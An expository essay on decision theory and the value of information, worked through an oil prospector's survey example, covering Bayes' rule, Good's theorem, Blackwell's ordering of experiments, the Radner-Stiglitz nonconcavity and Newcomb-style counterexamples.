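# When to gather information before acting: value, cost, and the risk of revealing oneself to an adversary

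## The choice between acting now and finding out more

An agent that is uncertain about its situation can often either act on what it already believes or gather more information first. A doctor can start a treatment or order a test first, and a city can replace a stretch of sewer or inspect it first. Decision theory, which studies the reasoning behind choices, treats gathering information as an option like any other, one that uses resources and has a range of possible results, and provides ways to work out when an agent should choose it. Game theory covers the same question when other agents can notice the information gathering and respond to it.

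Most of the mathematics dates from the mid-twentieth century. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their theory of games in 1944, along with a way of measuring preferences. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* followed in 1954, and Howard Raiffa's *Decision Analysis* later applied the methods to business problems such as where to drill for oil.

### States, acts and beliefs

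Much of the vocabulary comes from Savage's theory, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. A state is how the world is, in the respects that matter to the decision. The agent cannot control the state and is unsure which one is the true one. An act is something the agent can choose, and an outcome is what follows from a given act in a given state. Formally, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella leads to a soaking if it rains and a very pleasant stroll if it is dry, while taking the umbrella leads to a fairly pleasant stroll in either case.

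Two sets of numbers go on top of this. The agent's belief is its probabilities over the possible states: the prior before an observation, the posterior after it. Its payoffs, or utilities, measure how good each outcome is for it. The expected utility of an act is the average of its payoffs, weighted by belief:

EU(act) = sum over all states of P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

The standard theory tells an agent to choose the act for which this sum is largest.

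The usual way to measure utilities, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, uses lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and we vary the odds until they don't care which they get. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative distances between outcomes don't depend on them, which makes averaging utilities meaningful.

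Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries obey four conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. One condition, Independence, requires that a preference between two lotteries not depend on what they have in common. Many sensible people violate it. In the paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities yields both preferences. Decision theorists still disagree about whether people should revise these preferences or theorists should reject the condition.

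### A prospector and a survey

A prospector holds the right to drill at a site. Drilling pays +100 if there is oil and −40 if the ground is dry; leaving pays 0 either way. The prospector puts the chance of oil at 0.3. The expected payoff of drilling now is therefore

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−40) = 30 − 28 = 2

which beats leaving, though barely. Drilling breaks even when the chance of oil is 40/140, or about 0.29, so a very slightly gloomier prospector would walk away.

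The prospector's third option is to pay 5 for a survey of the rock, which comes back positive or negative. If there is oil, the result is positive 80% of the time; if the ground is dry, it is negative 80% of the time. The result is a signal, meaning an observation whose probability depends on the state. The signal is imperfect because the survey is wrong one time in five.

The survey does not affect whether there is oil in the ground. The standard framework assumes that, in the same way, choosing an act never changes the probabilities of the states. Decision theorists call this act-state independence. The assumption is safer for rock than for people, who may react to what the decision-maker does.

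To see what a positive result should do to the prospector's belief, imagine a thousand sites just like this one. About 300 have oil, and 240 of those give a positive result. The other 700 are dry, and 140 of those give a positive result too. That makes 380 positives in all, so the chance of a positive result is 0.38, and of the 380 sites 240 have oil. Bayes' rule is the same calculation written in probabilities:

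P(oil | positive) = P(positive | oil) × P(oil) / P(positive) = (0.8 × 0.3) / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The vertical bar means "given". For a negative result, which has a chance of 0.62, the rule gives

P(oil | negative) = (0.2 × 0.3) / 0.62 ≈ 0.10

A positive result raises the chance of oil to 0.63, even though the survey is right 80% of the time. The 80% figure is the chance of a positive result given oil, whereas the prospector needs the chance of oil given a positive result. The second is lower because dry sites are more than twice as common as sites with oil, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false positives. Weighted by the probability of each result, the two posteriors must average to the prior: 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 is 0.3, apart from rounding. The prospector therefore shouldn't expect the survey to raise the chance of oil on average.

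All of this arithmetic can be done before any survey. Pickering and Bickel (2006), in *The value of seismic information*, use Bayes' rule in this way to help oil companies judge whether to pay for a seismic survey. One of their cases is a repeat survey of a field where part of the reservoir may still hold oil or may have filled with water.

Analysts usually draw such a problem as a decision tree. In the convention that the CSEG Recorder's *Estimating the value of geophysics decision analysis* describes for the petroleum business, squares stand for points where the decision-maker chooses and circles for points where chance does. The prospector's tree starts at a square with three branches:

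- Leave. The branch ends at 0.
- Drill now. The branch runs to a circle, and from there to +100 with probability 0.3 or −40 with probability 0.7.
- Survey. The branch costs 5 and runs to a circle, where the result is positive with probability 0.38 or negative with probability 0.62. Each result leads to a new square, at which the prospector can drill or leave. Leaving ends at −5. Drilling leads to one more circle and then to +95 or −45, with the chance of oil at 0.63 on the positive side and 0.10 on the negative side.

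The position of the second square, after the survey result, matters most in the tree. On the "drill now" branch the prospector commits before learning anything, whereas on the survey branch the choice can depend on the result. Here the prospector should drill if the result puts the chance at 0.63, well above the break-even chance of 0.29, but not if it puts the chance at 0.10, well below it. A further calculation is needed to compare the value of that freedom with the fee of 5.

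The example is a simpler version of a classroom exercise about an oil wildcatter, someone who drills in unproven territory, which Harvard's *Unit IV Case Study* adapts from Raiffa. The exercise has more states and signals, but the method is the same. A dry hole loses $70,000, a "wet" one gains $50,000 and a "soaking" one gains $200,000, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so drilling without further study has an expected payoff of $20,000. A seismic sounding costs $10,000 and can reveal no structure underground, an open structure or a closed one. If it reveals no structure, the chance of a dry hole rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and drilling has an expected loss of about $30,500. If it reveals a closed structure, the chance of a dry hole falls to 0.21.

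The wildcatter is also averse to risk, which the simpler example leaves out. He owns $100,000 and would pay $60,000 to insure against an even chance of losing it all, although the expected loss is only $50,000. Someone that cautious would be unlikely to drill for an expected gain of 2. The prospector in the simpler example is risk-neutral, meaning that a unit of money is worth the same to him whether he is winning or losing, so money payoffs can serve as utilities and the fee is subtracted from the total.

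### Looking and doing

The prospector commissions a survey to observe, which makes it a measurement action. Drilling to extract the oil is a control action, which an agent takes for its effect on the world.

Formal models of repeated choice often separate acting from observing more sharply. *Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) studies models in which the agent chooses two actions at every step: a control action, which affects the environment, and a measurement action, which affects only what the agent observes. If the agent measures, it learns the exact state at a fixed cost; otherwise, it observes nothing. Some real problems come close to this. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives the example of radar, where the operator's choices affect the quality of the readings but not the target's movements.

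Some measurements change what they measure. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers a phone app that sends people messages to help relieve depression. The app also sends questionnaires about how users feel, which help it time the messages well. Too many questionnaires wear people out, and they may also stop responding to the messages. So it is safer to distinguish gathering information from other actions by purpose than by effect, and to expect a good deal of overlap.

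The textbook chapter artint.info's *The Value of Information and Control* notes that most actions both inform the agent and have some more direct effect on the world. This overlap does little harm to the calculation, because an information-seeking act needs no special rule. It goes into the decision tree beside the other acts, and its value comes from improving later choices. In the chapter's fire-alarm problem, checking for smoke carries a penalty of 20 units and has no direct benefit. The best plan still includes the check after someone reports a fire, because the decision whether to call for help can then depend on the result.

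Engineers met the same mixture in control theory, which deals with steering systems such as rockets and chemical plants. Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller acting on an uncertain process has to both direct it towards a goal and probe it, disturbing it a little to learn how it behaves. He called this dual control. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives everyday examples, such as walking closer to a sign to read it, and a small numerical one. An agent is unsure of its own position, with a variance of 2 just before it takes a reading. Its sensor gets worse with distance from a central point, with an error variance of 1 at the centre and 5 at two units away. If the agent plans to stay at the centre, it can expect about 0.55 nats of information from the reading (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If it plans to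 move out to two units, it can expect about 0.17 nats. By choosing where to go, the agent also determines how much it can expect to learn.

Sometimes information can be gathered first and acted on later. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) describes an approach in which engineers first feed a system inputs meant only for exploration, then design a controller from the data. The prospector who surveys before deciding whether to drill does much the same. But drilling also shows what is underground, far more reliably than the survey does. If the prospector also held the rights to the plot next door, the first well would be both a control action and a very expensive measurement action, because its result would help decide whether to drill there too.

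### Four kinds of cost

The fee of 5 is the simplest thing that looking can cost, and there are others.

1. Resources: the prospector pays a survey crew, and a robot that switches on a power-hungry sensor drains its battery.
2. Time: the wildcatter's option on the site has an expiry date, and a slow enough study would outlast it.
3. Side effects on the thing examined: the questionnaires that reveal how the app's users feel may also make them harder to help.
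4. Knowledge given to an opponent: a survey crew in a field lets rival companies guess that somebody thinks there is oil under it.

Unlike the other three, the fourth cost depends on how someone else responds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges: a safe one, one under a cliff that drops rocks, and one full of cobras. By watching for a while, the traveller might estimate the danger at 10% for the rocks and 20% for the cobras. Watching does not change those figures, because rocks and cobras do not react to being watched. But if an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, her choice of bridge depends on what she expects the traveller to do, and seeing the traveller study the cliff gives her a clue. The prospector's rivals are in her position. The American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Oil Scouts* recounts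 that, from the industry's early days, companies relied on scouts to report on other people's wells, including their depth and test results. The cost of a survey attracting a scout's attention is not fixed. It may be nothing if the rivals are short of money, or most of the site's value if they can buy the surrounding land first.

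## How much a piece of information is worth

The prospector still has to weigh the fee of 5 against the benefit of deciding after the survey instead of before it. That benefit, called the value of information, is his expected payoff if he decides with the survey result minus his expected payoff if he decides without it.

### Choosing before or after averaging

It helps to begin with a survey that is never wrong. The prospector would then drill if there was oil, for 100, and leave if the ground was dry, for 0. Oil has a chance of 0.3, so before he hears the answer he can expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30. Without the survey his best act is to drill, for an expected payoff of 2. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 28 to him. The general formula is

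value of perfect information = Σ P(state) × max u(act, state) − max Σ P(state) × u(act, state)

where Σ adds up over the states and max picks the best act. The first term is an expected maximum and the second a maximum expectation. They contain the same probabilities and payoffs, and only the order of the two operations differs. An agent who knows the state can choose a different act in each one, and we average over those choices. An agent who doesn't know it has to average first and then live with one act in every state.

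For a signal that may mislead, the agent chooses an act for each signal instead of each state:

value of a signal = Σ P(signal) × max EU(act | signal) − max EU(act)

The real survey has a 0.38 chance of coming back positive, and drilling then has an expected payoff of about 48.4. After a negative result, the prospector leaves and gets 0. Deciding after the survey is worth 0.38 × 48.4 = 18.4, against 2 for deciding now, so the survey is worth 16.4. Its net value after the fee is 11.4, so he should order the survey. He can also turn down any survey priced above 28, however accurate it is.

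The same steps work for a survey of any accuracy q, from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1. If the prospector drills only after a positive result, he can expect 0.3q × 100 − 0.7(1 − q) × 40, or 58q − 28. Subtracting the 2 he could expect from drilling without a survey leaves 58q − 30. If that is negative, he does better to drill whatever the result, so the survey's value is the larger of 0 and 58q − 30. A 60% survey is worth 4.8, just short of the fee. A survey less than about 51.7% accurate is worth nothing, even though a 51% survey shifts the odds of oil slightly.

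Decision analysts trace this calculation to two works of the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) applied utility and subjective probability to practical questions about sampling. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) illustrated perfect information with a clairvoyant who always answers correctly and charges for it. Teachers still use this device. The University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions*, for example, introduces perfect information as the forecast of an expert who is always right.

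Howard's example is a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company is unsure both what the work will cost and what the lowest rival bid will be. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $2 million, independent of the cost. Without further information, the company's best bid is $1.25 million, which wins three times in eight and has an expected profit of about $281,000. If a clairvoyant revealed the lowest rival bid, the company could undercut it by a dollar, or stay out if that bid was below the expected cost. This would double the expected profit, so the information is worth about $281,000. A clairvoyant who revealed the company's own cost would add only about $10,000, because the company would still have to guess the lowest rival bid. The company can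 therefore work out which uncertainty is worth more to resolve before it pays for any information.

Subtracting a fee at the end, as the prospector does, is valid only under a condition that Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, call the delta property. If every prize in a lottery rises by some amount, the sum the agent would accept in place of the lottery must rise by the same amount. A risk-neutral prospector meets this condition, but someone who becomes more cautious as he gets poorer does not, because paying the fee changes how he feels about the gamble that follows. Chavas and Pope (1984), in *Information*, give a definition that covers him too. They define the signal's value as the highest price at which buying the signal before deciding leaves him with at least as much expected utility as going without it.

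### Results that would change nothing

All of the 16.4 comes from the negative result. A positive result gains the prospector nothing, because he was going to drill anyway. If the result is negative, which has a probability of 0.62, he avoids drilling a well that would have lost him about 26.5 on average, so the expected gain is 0.62 × 26.5 = 16.4.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show the value of information as a gap on a graph. The horizontal axis is the agent's belief, and a curve gives the expected payoff of the best act at each belief. The prospector's curve is flat at 0 until the chance of oil reaches the break-even point of 0.29, then rises in a straight line to 100. At his prior of 0.3, its height is 2. The survey moves his belief to either 0.63, where the height is 48.4, or 0.10, where it is 0. The average of these heights, weighted by the chance of each result, is 18.4, so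 the gap is 16.4. If both beliefs had been on the same straight stretch as the prior, the average would have equaled the height at the prior and the gap would have been zero.

This also holds with more than two states and two acts. De Lara and Gossner (2019) proved in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information has positive value if and only if it has some chance of moving the agent's belief outside the set of beliefs at which the present act is optimal. For the prospector, that set runs from 0.29 to 1. A negative result from a 51% survey lowers his belief from 0.30 to just under 0.292, which is still in the set, so the survey has no value to him.

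Heckerman and Horvitz worked on Pathfinder, a program that uses the same rule to help pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. It recommends a test only when the test's value exceeds its cost. In their simplest model, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds C/(C + B), where C is the loss from treating a healthy patient and B is the gain from treating a sick one. With C = 40 and B = 100, the threshold is 0.29, the same as the prospector's. A test is worth nothing, however accurate, if the probability would stay on the same side of the threshold after either result.

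A survey that is 80% accurate can fail in this way. A prospector who put the chance of oil at 0.8 would still put it at 0.5 after a negative result, and would still drill. The survey is therefore worth nothing to him, though it is worth 16.4 to a less confident prospector with the same rock, payoffs and equipment.

### Entropy and decision value

It is tempting to measure information by how much uncertainty it removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is Claude Shannon's entropy,

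H = −Σ P(state) × log P(state)

The unit of entropy is the bit with base-2 logarithms and the nat with natural logarithms. An even chance of oil has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has 0. The formula contains no payoffs, so an engineer can use it before anyone has decided what the information is for.

Chavas and Pope observe, however, that entropy generally has no relation to the value of information in a particular decision, and economists have made little use of it for that reason. In the drilling example, learning the truth at a prior of 0.3 removes all 0.88 bits of entropy and is worth 28. At a prior of 0.5 it removes a full bit but is worth only 20, because the prospector is further from his break-even point and less likely to be making a mistake. The 80% survey removes similar amounts of entropy on average for the prospector at 0.3 (about 0.24 bits) and the confident one at 0.8 (about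 0.18 bits), but it is worth 16.4 to the first and nothing to the second. A positive result even leaves the prospector at 0.3 more uncertain than he was, because it raises his probability to 0.63, which is closer to an even chance.

In at least one setting, the value of a signal equals the reduction in entropy it brings. Kenneth Arrow showed this for a competitive exchange economy where utility is the logarithm of wealth. Chavas and Pope add that the equality is in units of utility, which limits its use in pricing. Elsewhere, the reduction in entropy is at best a rough estimate of a signal's value, and it is badly inaccurate when much of the uncertainty concerns things that don't affect the choice.

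### Signals that need each other

In Howard's bidding problem, learning both the cost and the lowest rival bid exactly would be worth about $302,000. That is some $10,000 more than the sum of their separate values, because knowing either one makes the other more useful.

In the extreme case, each of two signals is worthless without the other. Suppose two experts each see a different toss of a fair coin, and someone must estimate the probability that the tosses differ. Seeing one toss leaves that probability at 1/2, but seeing both settles the question. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) puts the value of either signal alone at 0 and of the pair at 1/4, which is the entire squared error of an uninformed guess of 1/2.

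The oilfield example also has such pairs. A single 51% survey is worth nothing to the prospector, and neither is a second one on its own. But if he ordered both and their errors were independent, two negative results would lower his belief to 0.283, below the break-even point of 0.286, and he would leave. The pair is therefore worth about 0.08, which is small but more than zero.

In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) call signals substitutes if each is worth less when the agent already has more of the others, and complements if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air begins to condense) are complements, because neither alone is a strong sign of rain, but rain is likely when the two are close. Chen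 and Waggoner also proved that, trivial cases aside, no signals are substitutes for every decision, so whether two sources duplicate each other depends partly on what the agent wants to do with them.

Whether signals are substitutes or complements affects how hard it is to choose which ones to buy on a budget. Chen and Waggoner show that if the signals are substitutes, a fast algorithm can always find a selection worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best one within the budget. If they are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best selection's value without an exponentially growing number of checks. It has to try combinations, because examining signals one at a time doesn't show which ones are valuable together.

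Many practical systems still judge signals one at a time. Heckerman and colleagues call this approach myopic. The program values each test as if the agent would act straight after it, and stops when no single test is worth its price. It can therefore stop while some pair of tests is still worth buying. Suppose the prospector could order several 80% surveys in one batch, with independent errors, at a reduced price of 2.5 each.

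| Surveys ordered | Value | Added by the last survey | Net value at 2.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.40 | 16.40 | 13.90 |
| 2 | 16.72 | 0.32 | 11.72 |
| 3 | 21.97 | 5.25 | 14.47 |

The second survey adds almost nothing. If it disagrees with the first, the two cancel out and the prospector is back at 0.3, where he started. A third survey breaks such ties. A buyer who considers only one more survey at a time therefore stops after the first, even though buying three would be better.

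Heckerman and colleagues catch some of these cases by ranking the tests by net value. If no single test is worth doing, they work out the value of the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any batch is worth doing, the agent does the first test and repeats the analysis. This leaves out most combinations, including a good pair whose members rank far apart. It is less clear how much judging tests singly worsens decisions in practice. The same paper cites a 1968 study by Anthony Gorry in which a myopic program for diagnosing congenital heart disease was not significantly less accurate as a result. However, symptoms of one disease often duplicate each other, which makes it easier to judge tests singly.

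### Signals that are better for everyone

The value of a signal generally depends on the agent's prior and payoffs, but sometimes one signal is better than another whoever uses it.

If a clerk reversed one in six of the 80% survey's results at random, the reports would be right 70% of the time. A 70% survey is therefore as good as the 80% survey with these random errors added, so nobody who can have the 80% survey would prefer the 70% one. Statisticians call the 70% survey a garbling of the 80% survey because one can produce it by randomly scrambling the 80% survey's results, with probabilities that don't depend on the state.

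*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the mathematician's proof that three conditions on a pair of signals are equivalent: the second signal is a garbling of the first; every strategy open to someone with the second is also open to someone with the first; and every expected-utility maximiser, with any prior and any payoffs, likes the first at least as well. One direction is easy to prove. If the second signal is a garbling of the first, someone with the first can scramble it and copy what someone with the second would do. The harder part is showing that if the second is not a garbling of the first, it does strictly better in at least one decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof.

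Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the ordering from Henri Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman, and proved the equivalence only for two states. Sherman and Charles Stein extended the result to more states, for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

Blackwell's 1951 paper gives a simple test for comparing two signals when there are two states and each signal has two possible results. The test starts with even odds on the states and finds the posterior probability of one state after each result. The first signal is at least as informative as the second if its higher posterior is at least as high and its lower posterior is at least as low. This fits the observation in QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* that garbling a signal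 can only pull beliefs back towards the prior.

The test also shows how easily two surveys can be impossible to rank. Take a new survey that always detects oil but gives a false positive at half of all dry sites. Starting from an even chance of oil, it moves the probability to 0.67 or 0, while the 80% survey moves it to 0.8 or 0.2. The test ranks neither above the other, because the new survey's low result is lower but its high result is not as high. For the prospector, the new survey is worth 14, less than the old one's 16.4. But if a dry hole cost only 20 instead of 40, the new survey would be worth 7 and the old one 5.2. Missing oil is the more serious mistake when drilling is cheap, and the new survey never misses it.

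Most pairs of signals cannot be ranked, because a ranking requires all possible users to agree, and two signals usually differ in which mistakes they prevent. Agreement is even rarer when there are more states. Blackwell considers three states and a signal that is positive with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 in them. This signal ranks above another two-result signal only if the other signal's middle probability is exactly halfway between its outer two. A signal with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 is a garbling of the first, but one with 0.4, 0.51 and 0.6 cannot be ranked against it.

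When the ordering does apply, a researcher can use it to choose between experiments without knowing the payoffs. In Blackwell's application, the researcher knows how common two traits are (say a gene variant and a disease) and wants to find out whether they occur independently or overlap at some other known rate. The researcher can draw each person from those with the variant, those without the variant, those with the disease or those without the disease. Blackwell proved that drawing everyone from the rarest of these four groups is at least as good as any other mix, whatever the researcher will do with the answer.

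*Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) relaxes the garbling requirement for decision-makers who have a set of possible priors instead of one. A garbling must link the two signals through a matrix with no negative entries and columns that sum to 1, but this variant allows any matrix. More pairs of signals can therefore be ranked, though only for these decision-makers.

### The first small amount

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that, unlike the first unit of most goods, the first small amount of information is often worth less than later amounts and can have a marginal value of zero.

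They indexed signals by a number θ, with θ = 0 for pure noise, and looked at how fast a signal's value rises as θ increases from zero. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent must estimate it, and the penalty is the squared error. A signal with accuracy 0.5 + θ moves the agent's estimate from 0.5 to 0.5 + θ or 0.5 − θ, and its value is θ². That is 0.0001 at θ = 0.01 and 0.01 at θ = 0.1. A slightly better belief changes the agent's act only slightly, and this gains almost nothing because the old act was already the best one for the old belief.

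The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and signals, that the probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly as θ rises from zero, and that the agent's best act also changes continuously, starting from one act that is the same for every signal. Under these conditions, the value of information has zero slope at θ = 0, so if the information is ever useful, its value must rise faster at some higher θ. Economists call this a nonconcavity. If every unit of θ has the same positive price, a small enough amount always costs more than it is worth. The agent therefore buys either none or a substantial amount, and demand jumps from one to the other as the price falls.

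Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extended the theorem to infinitely many states and signals, which most economic models of learning have. They also showed what happens when a condition fails, and two of their cases carry over to drilling:

- The agent is exactly torn between two acts. If the prospector's prior were exactly at the break-even point, the slightest hint would decide the matter. Each percentage point of accuracy above 50% would be worth about 0.57, from the first one on.
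- A small amount of information occasionally reveals everything. If a survey tells the truth for certain with probability θ and otherwise comes back blank, its value to the prospector is 28θ, which rises at a steady rate from zero.

Measuring information by the number of independent observations can also avoid the problem, and several well-behaved models of demand measure it this way. But Chade and Schlee built an example with a simple quadratic payoff in which each further observation is worth more than the last. They also show that the effect doesn't come from a bad choice of units. Measuring market research in something other than hours changes the cost curve along with the value curve, so the difference between them is still nonconcave. They conclude that the conditions are strong, but that some kind of nonconcavity is hard to rule out. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient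 condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, later found a condition on the signals alone that makes the marginal value zero whatever the agent's preferences.

Radner and Stiglitz conceded that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) measures it by how far, on average, a signal moves beliefs away from the prior. The reduction in entropy is one such measure. Many different signals can contain the same amount of information, and he assumes that the agent gets the one most useful for the decision. Under these assumptions, the value of information is concave in its amount, and the first small amount is worth something. The main step of the proof compares a large signal with a small one. The agent can toss a coin to decide which to receive, and so get the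 average amount of information and the average value. The best signal with that average amount must be worth at least as much as the coin toss.

Whitmeyer finds that if the agent instead gets the worst signal of each size, the first small amount of information is worthless at almost every prior. The drilling example shows how much the choice of signal matters. A 51% survey removes about as much entropy as a one-in-3,600 chance of learning the truth, but only the chance of learning the truth is worth anything to the prospector. Whitmeyer's result therefore suits a buyer who can design the signal, such as an auditor who checks a few accounts thoroughly instead of glancing at all of them. A prospector who can only pay a survey crew for more hours, each of which makes the same noisy estimate slightly more accurate, is closer to the case Radner and Stiglitz described.

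## Whether free information is always worth having

In the drilling example, a survey can be worth nothing to the prospector, but its value before subtracting its price is never negative. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, very generally, when an observation is free, an agent can expect to do at least as well by looking first as by choosing at once. The theorem relies on several assumptions, and philosophers have found cases where each fails.

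### Good's theorem

Pick any act a. Before the agent looks, the expected utility of a is the average of what it will be after each possible signal:

EU(a) = Σ P(signal) × EU(a | signal)

After any given signal, the best act is at least as good as a. Averaging over the signals therefore gives

Σ P(signal) × max EU(act | signal) ≥ EU(a)

Choosing the best act after each signal does at least as well on average as always choosing the act that is best now, so the value of a free signal cannot be negative. In mathematical terms, the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The signal has zero value only if some single act is among the best after every signal.

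For the prospector, the whole gain comes from the negative result, after which he leaves instead of drilling.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the proof to a choice between tax systems. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one system on the whole country or pick the best system for each region. Picking by region can't do worse, because the government could still pick the same system everywhere. Each region stands for a possible signal, and its population stands for the probability of that signal.

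Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less. Ayer was criticizing the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view, a racehorse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it and another given many additional facts, and both probabilities are correct. Strictly, Ayer was asking about evidence one already has, while the theorem is about gathering more. Good answered that consulting one's own records is also an observation. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, think this confuses using all the evidence one has with seeking new evidence.

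Others had reached much the same result before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reproduces his diagram, a curve of the best expected payoff at each belief, like the one for the prospector. Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics*. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) draws attention to an argument that the Polish logician Hosiasson published in 1931 and most later writers missed. In one of her examples, a playing card lying face down has a 3/13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king), but if its back is marked, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the chance is 1/5. She showed that someone who makes a series of bets on such events has a total expected gain at least as large with more information as with less.

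Good's version of the theorem assumes that:

1. Looking costs nothing and doesn't change what any act pays in any state.
2. The states are equally probable whether or not the agent looks, which is part of act-state independence.
3. The agent knows that it will revise its belief by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.
4. The things it might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in every state.
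5. Its belief is a single set of probabilities, one for each state.
6. It maximises expected utility.

### Spoiled endings

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, shows with an example that a rational person may turn down free information. Suppose someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and prefers the novel for its suspense. He could first read a free summary of the novel's plot, but that would spoil it. He would then choose the biography, and enjoy it less than he would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel.

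Bradley and Steele would say that the summary isn't free, because knowing the ending lowers the payoff of reading the book. They say the same about a friend's offer to reveal the details of a surprise party. This keeps the theorem true, but before relying on it, an agent has to check whether the information itself would change the payoffs, as well as what it costs. A geological survey wouldn't change them, because oil is worth the same to a prospector who expected it.

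### Looking as a sign

Good's proof also assumes that the states have the same probabilities whether or not the agent looks. This assumption fails if a rival reacts to the survey crew, or if the test damages the thing tested. As an example of a damaging test, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. Philosophers have paid more attention to cases where looking doesn't affect the state but is evidence about it.

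The best known of these starts from Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. An experimenter has already predicted his choice, and she put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected him to take that box alone. Suppose her predictions are right 99% of the time.

Evidential decision theory weights outcomes by their probability given the act. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that the million is there, so its expected payoff is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory considers only the act's effects. The million is either already in the box or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way.

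Skyrms adds a free peek into the opaque box, and the experimenter warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. If an evidential decision theorist peeked, he would take both boxes whatever he saw, because the contents would no longer be in doubt. Peeking is therefore a sign that he will take both, and so that the opaque box is empty. With the figures above, he expects $11,000 if he peeks and $990,000 if he doesn't, so he would pay up to $979,000 to avoid a free look.

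The proof fails here because the probability that the million is there differs between people who peek and people who don't. Schwarz shows that the usual formula can then be badly wrong. Someone convinced he will decline the peek and take one box is nearly certain that the million is there. The formula therefore gives peeking and taking both boxes an expected payoff close to $1,001,000, even though people who peek nearly always find an empty box.

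Skyrms argues that the theorem holds in causal decision theory. He treats the states as the causal background that the agent's act cannot influence, and weights them by their present probabilities. If the results of looking affect neither the payoffs nor the chance of each outcome given an act and a state, Good's proof still works. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes whether or not she peeks, so peeking is useless but harmless.

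Schwarz finds this argument unconvincing and offers two counterexamples. In the one he calls Rain, someone must take a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected them to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The other box is empty, and the weather does not affect the contents of either. They think the two predictions equally likely. If they don't look, they will take the white box, which has an expected payoff of $1. If they do look, they will become confident that the predictor expected it, and will take the black box. By their current estimate, the black box has an expected payoff of only $0.50, so they should not look.

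A defender of Skyrms could reply that the chooser doesn't trust his own later belief. The chooser now gives a probability of 0.5 to the prediction that he would look, but knows that looking would make him almost certain of it. The most general version of Skyrms's theorem excludes beliefs that shift in a direction the agent can foresee, so on this reply the theorem still holds but applies to fewer cases.

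It doesn't deal with Schwarz's other case, where the difficulty concerns the person who does not look. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes someone would take without evidence, and has put $1 in that box. A bystander who saw her do it hands him a note naming the box, and he is 90% confident that the note is true. If he ignores the note, he gets the dollar for certain. If he reads it and follows it, his expected payoff is $0.90. Suppose he can't tell in advance which box he would take. Each box then seems worth $0.50, so the usual formula values the note at $0.40, although reading it costs him $0.10 on average. The formula doesn't account for the fact that he would choose the right box without the note. He could avoid the loss by settling on a box before reading the note, since he would then know where the dollar was.

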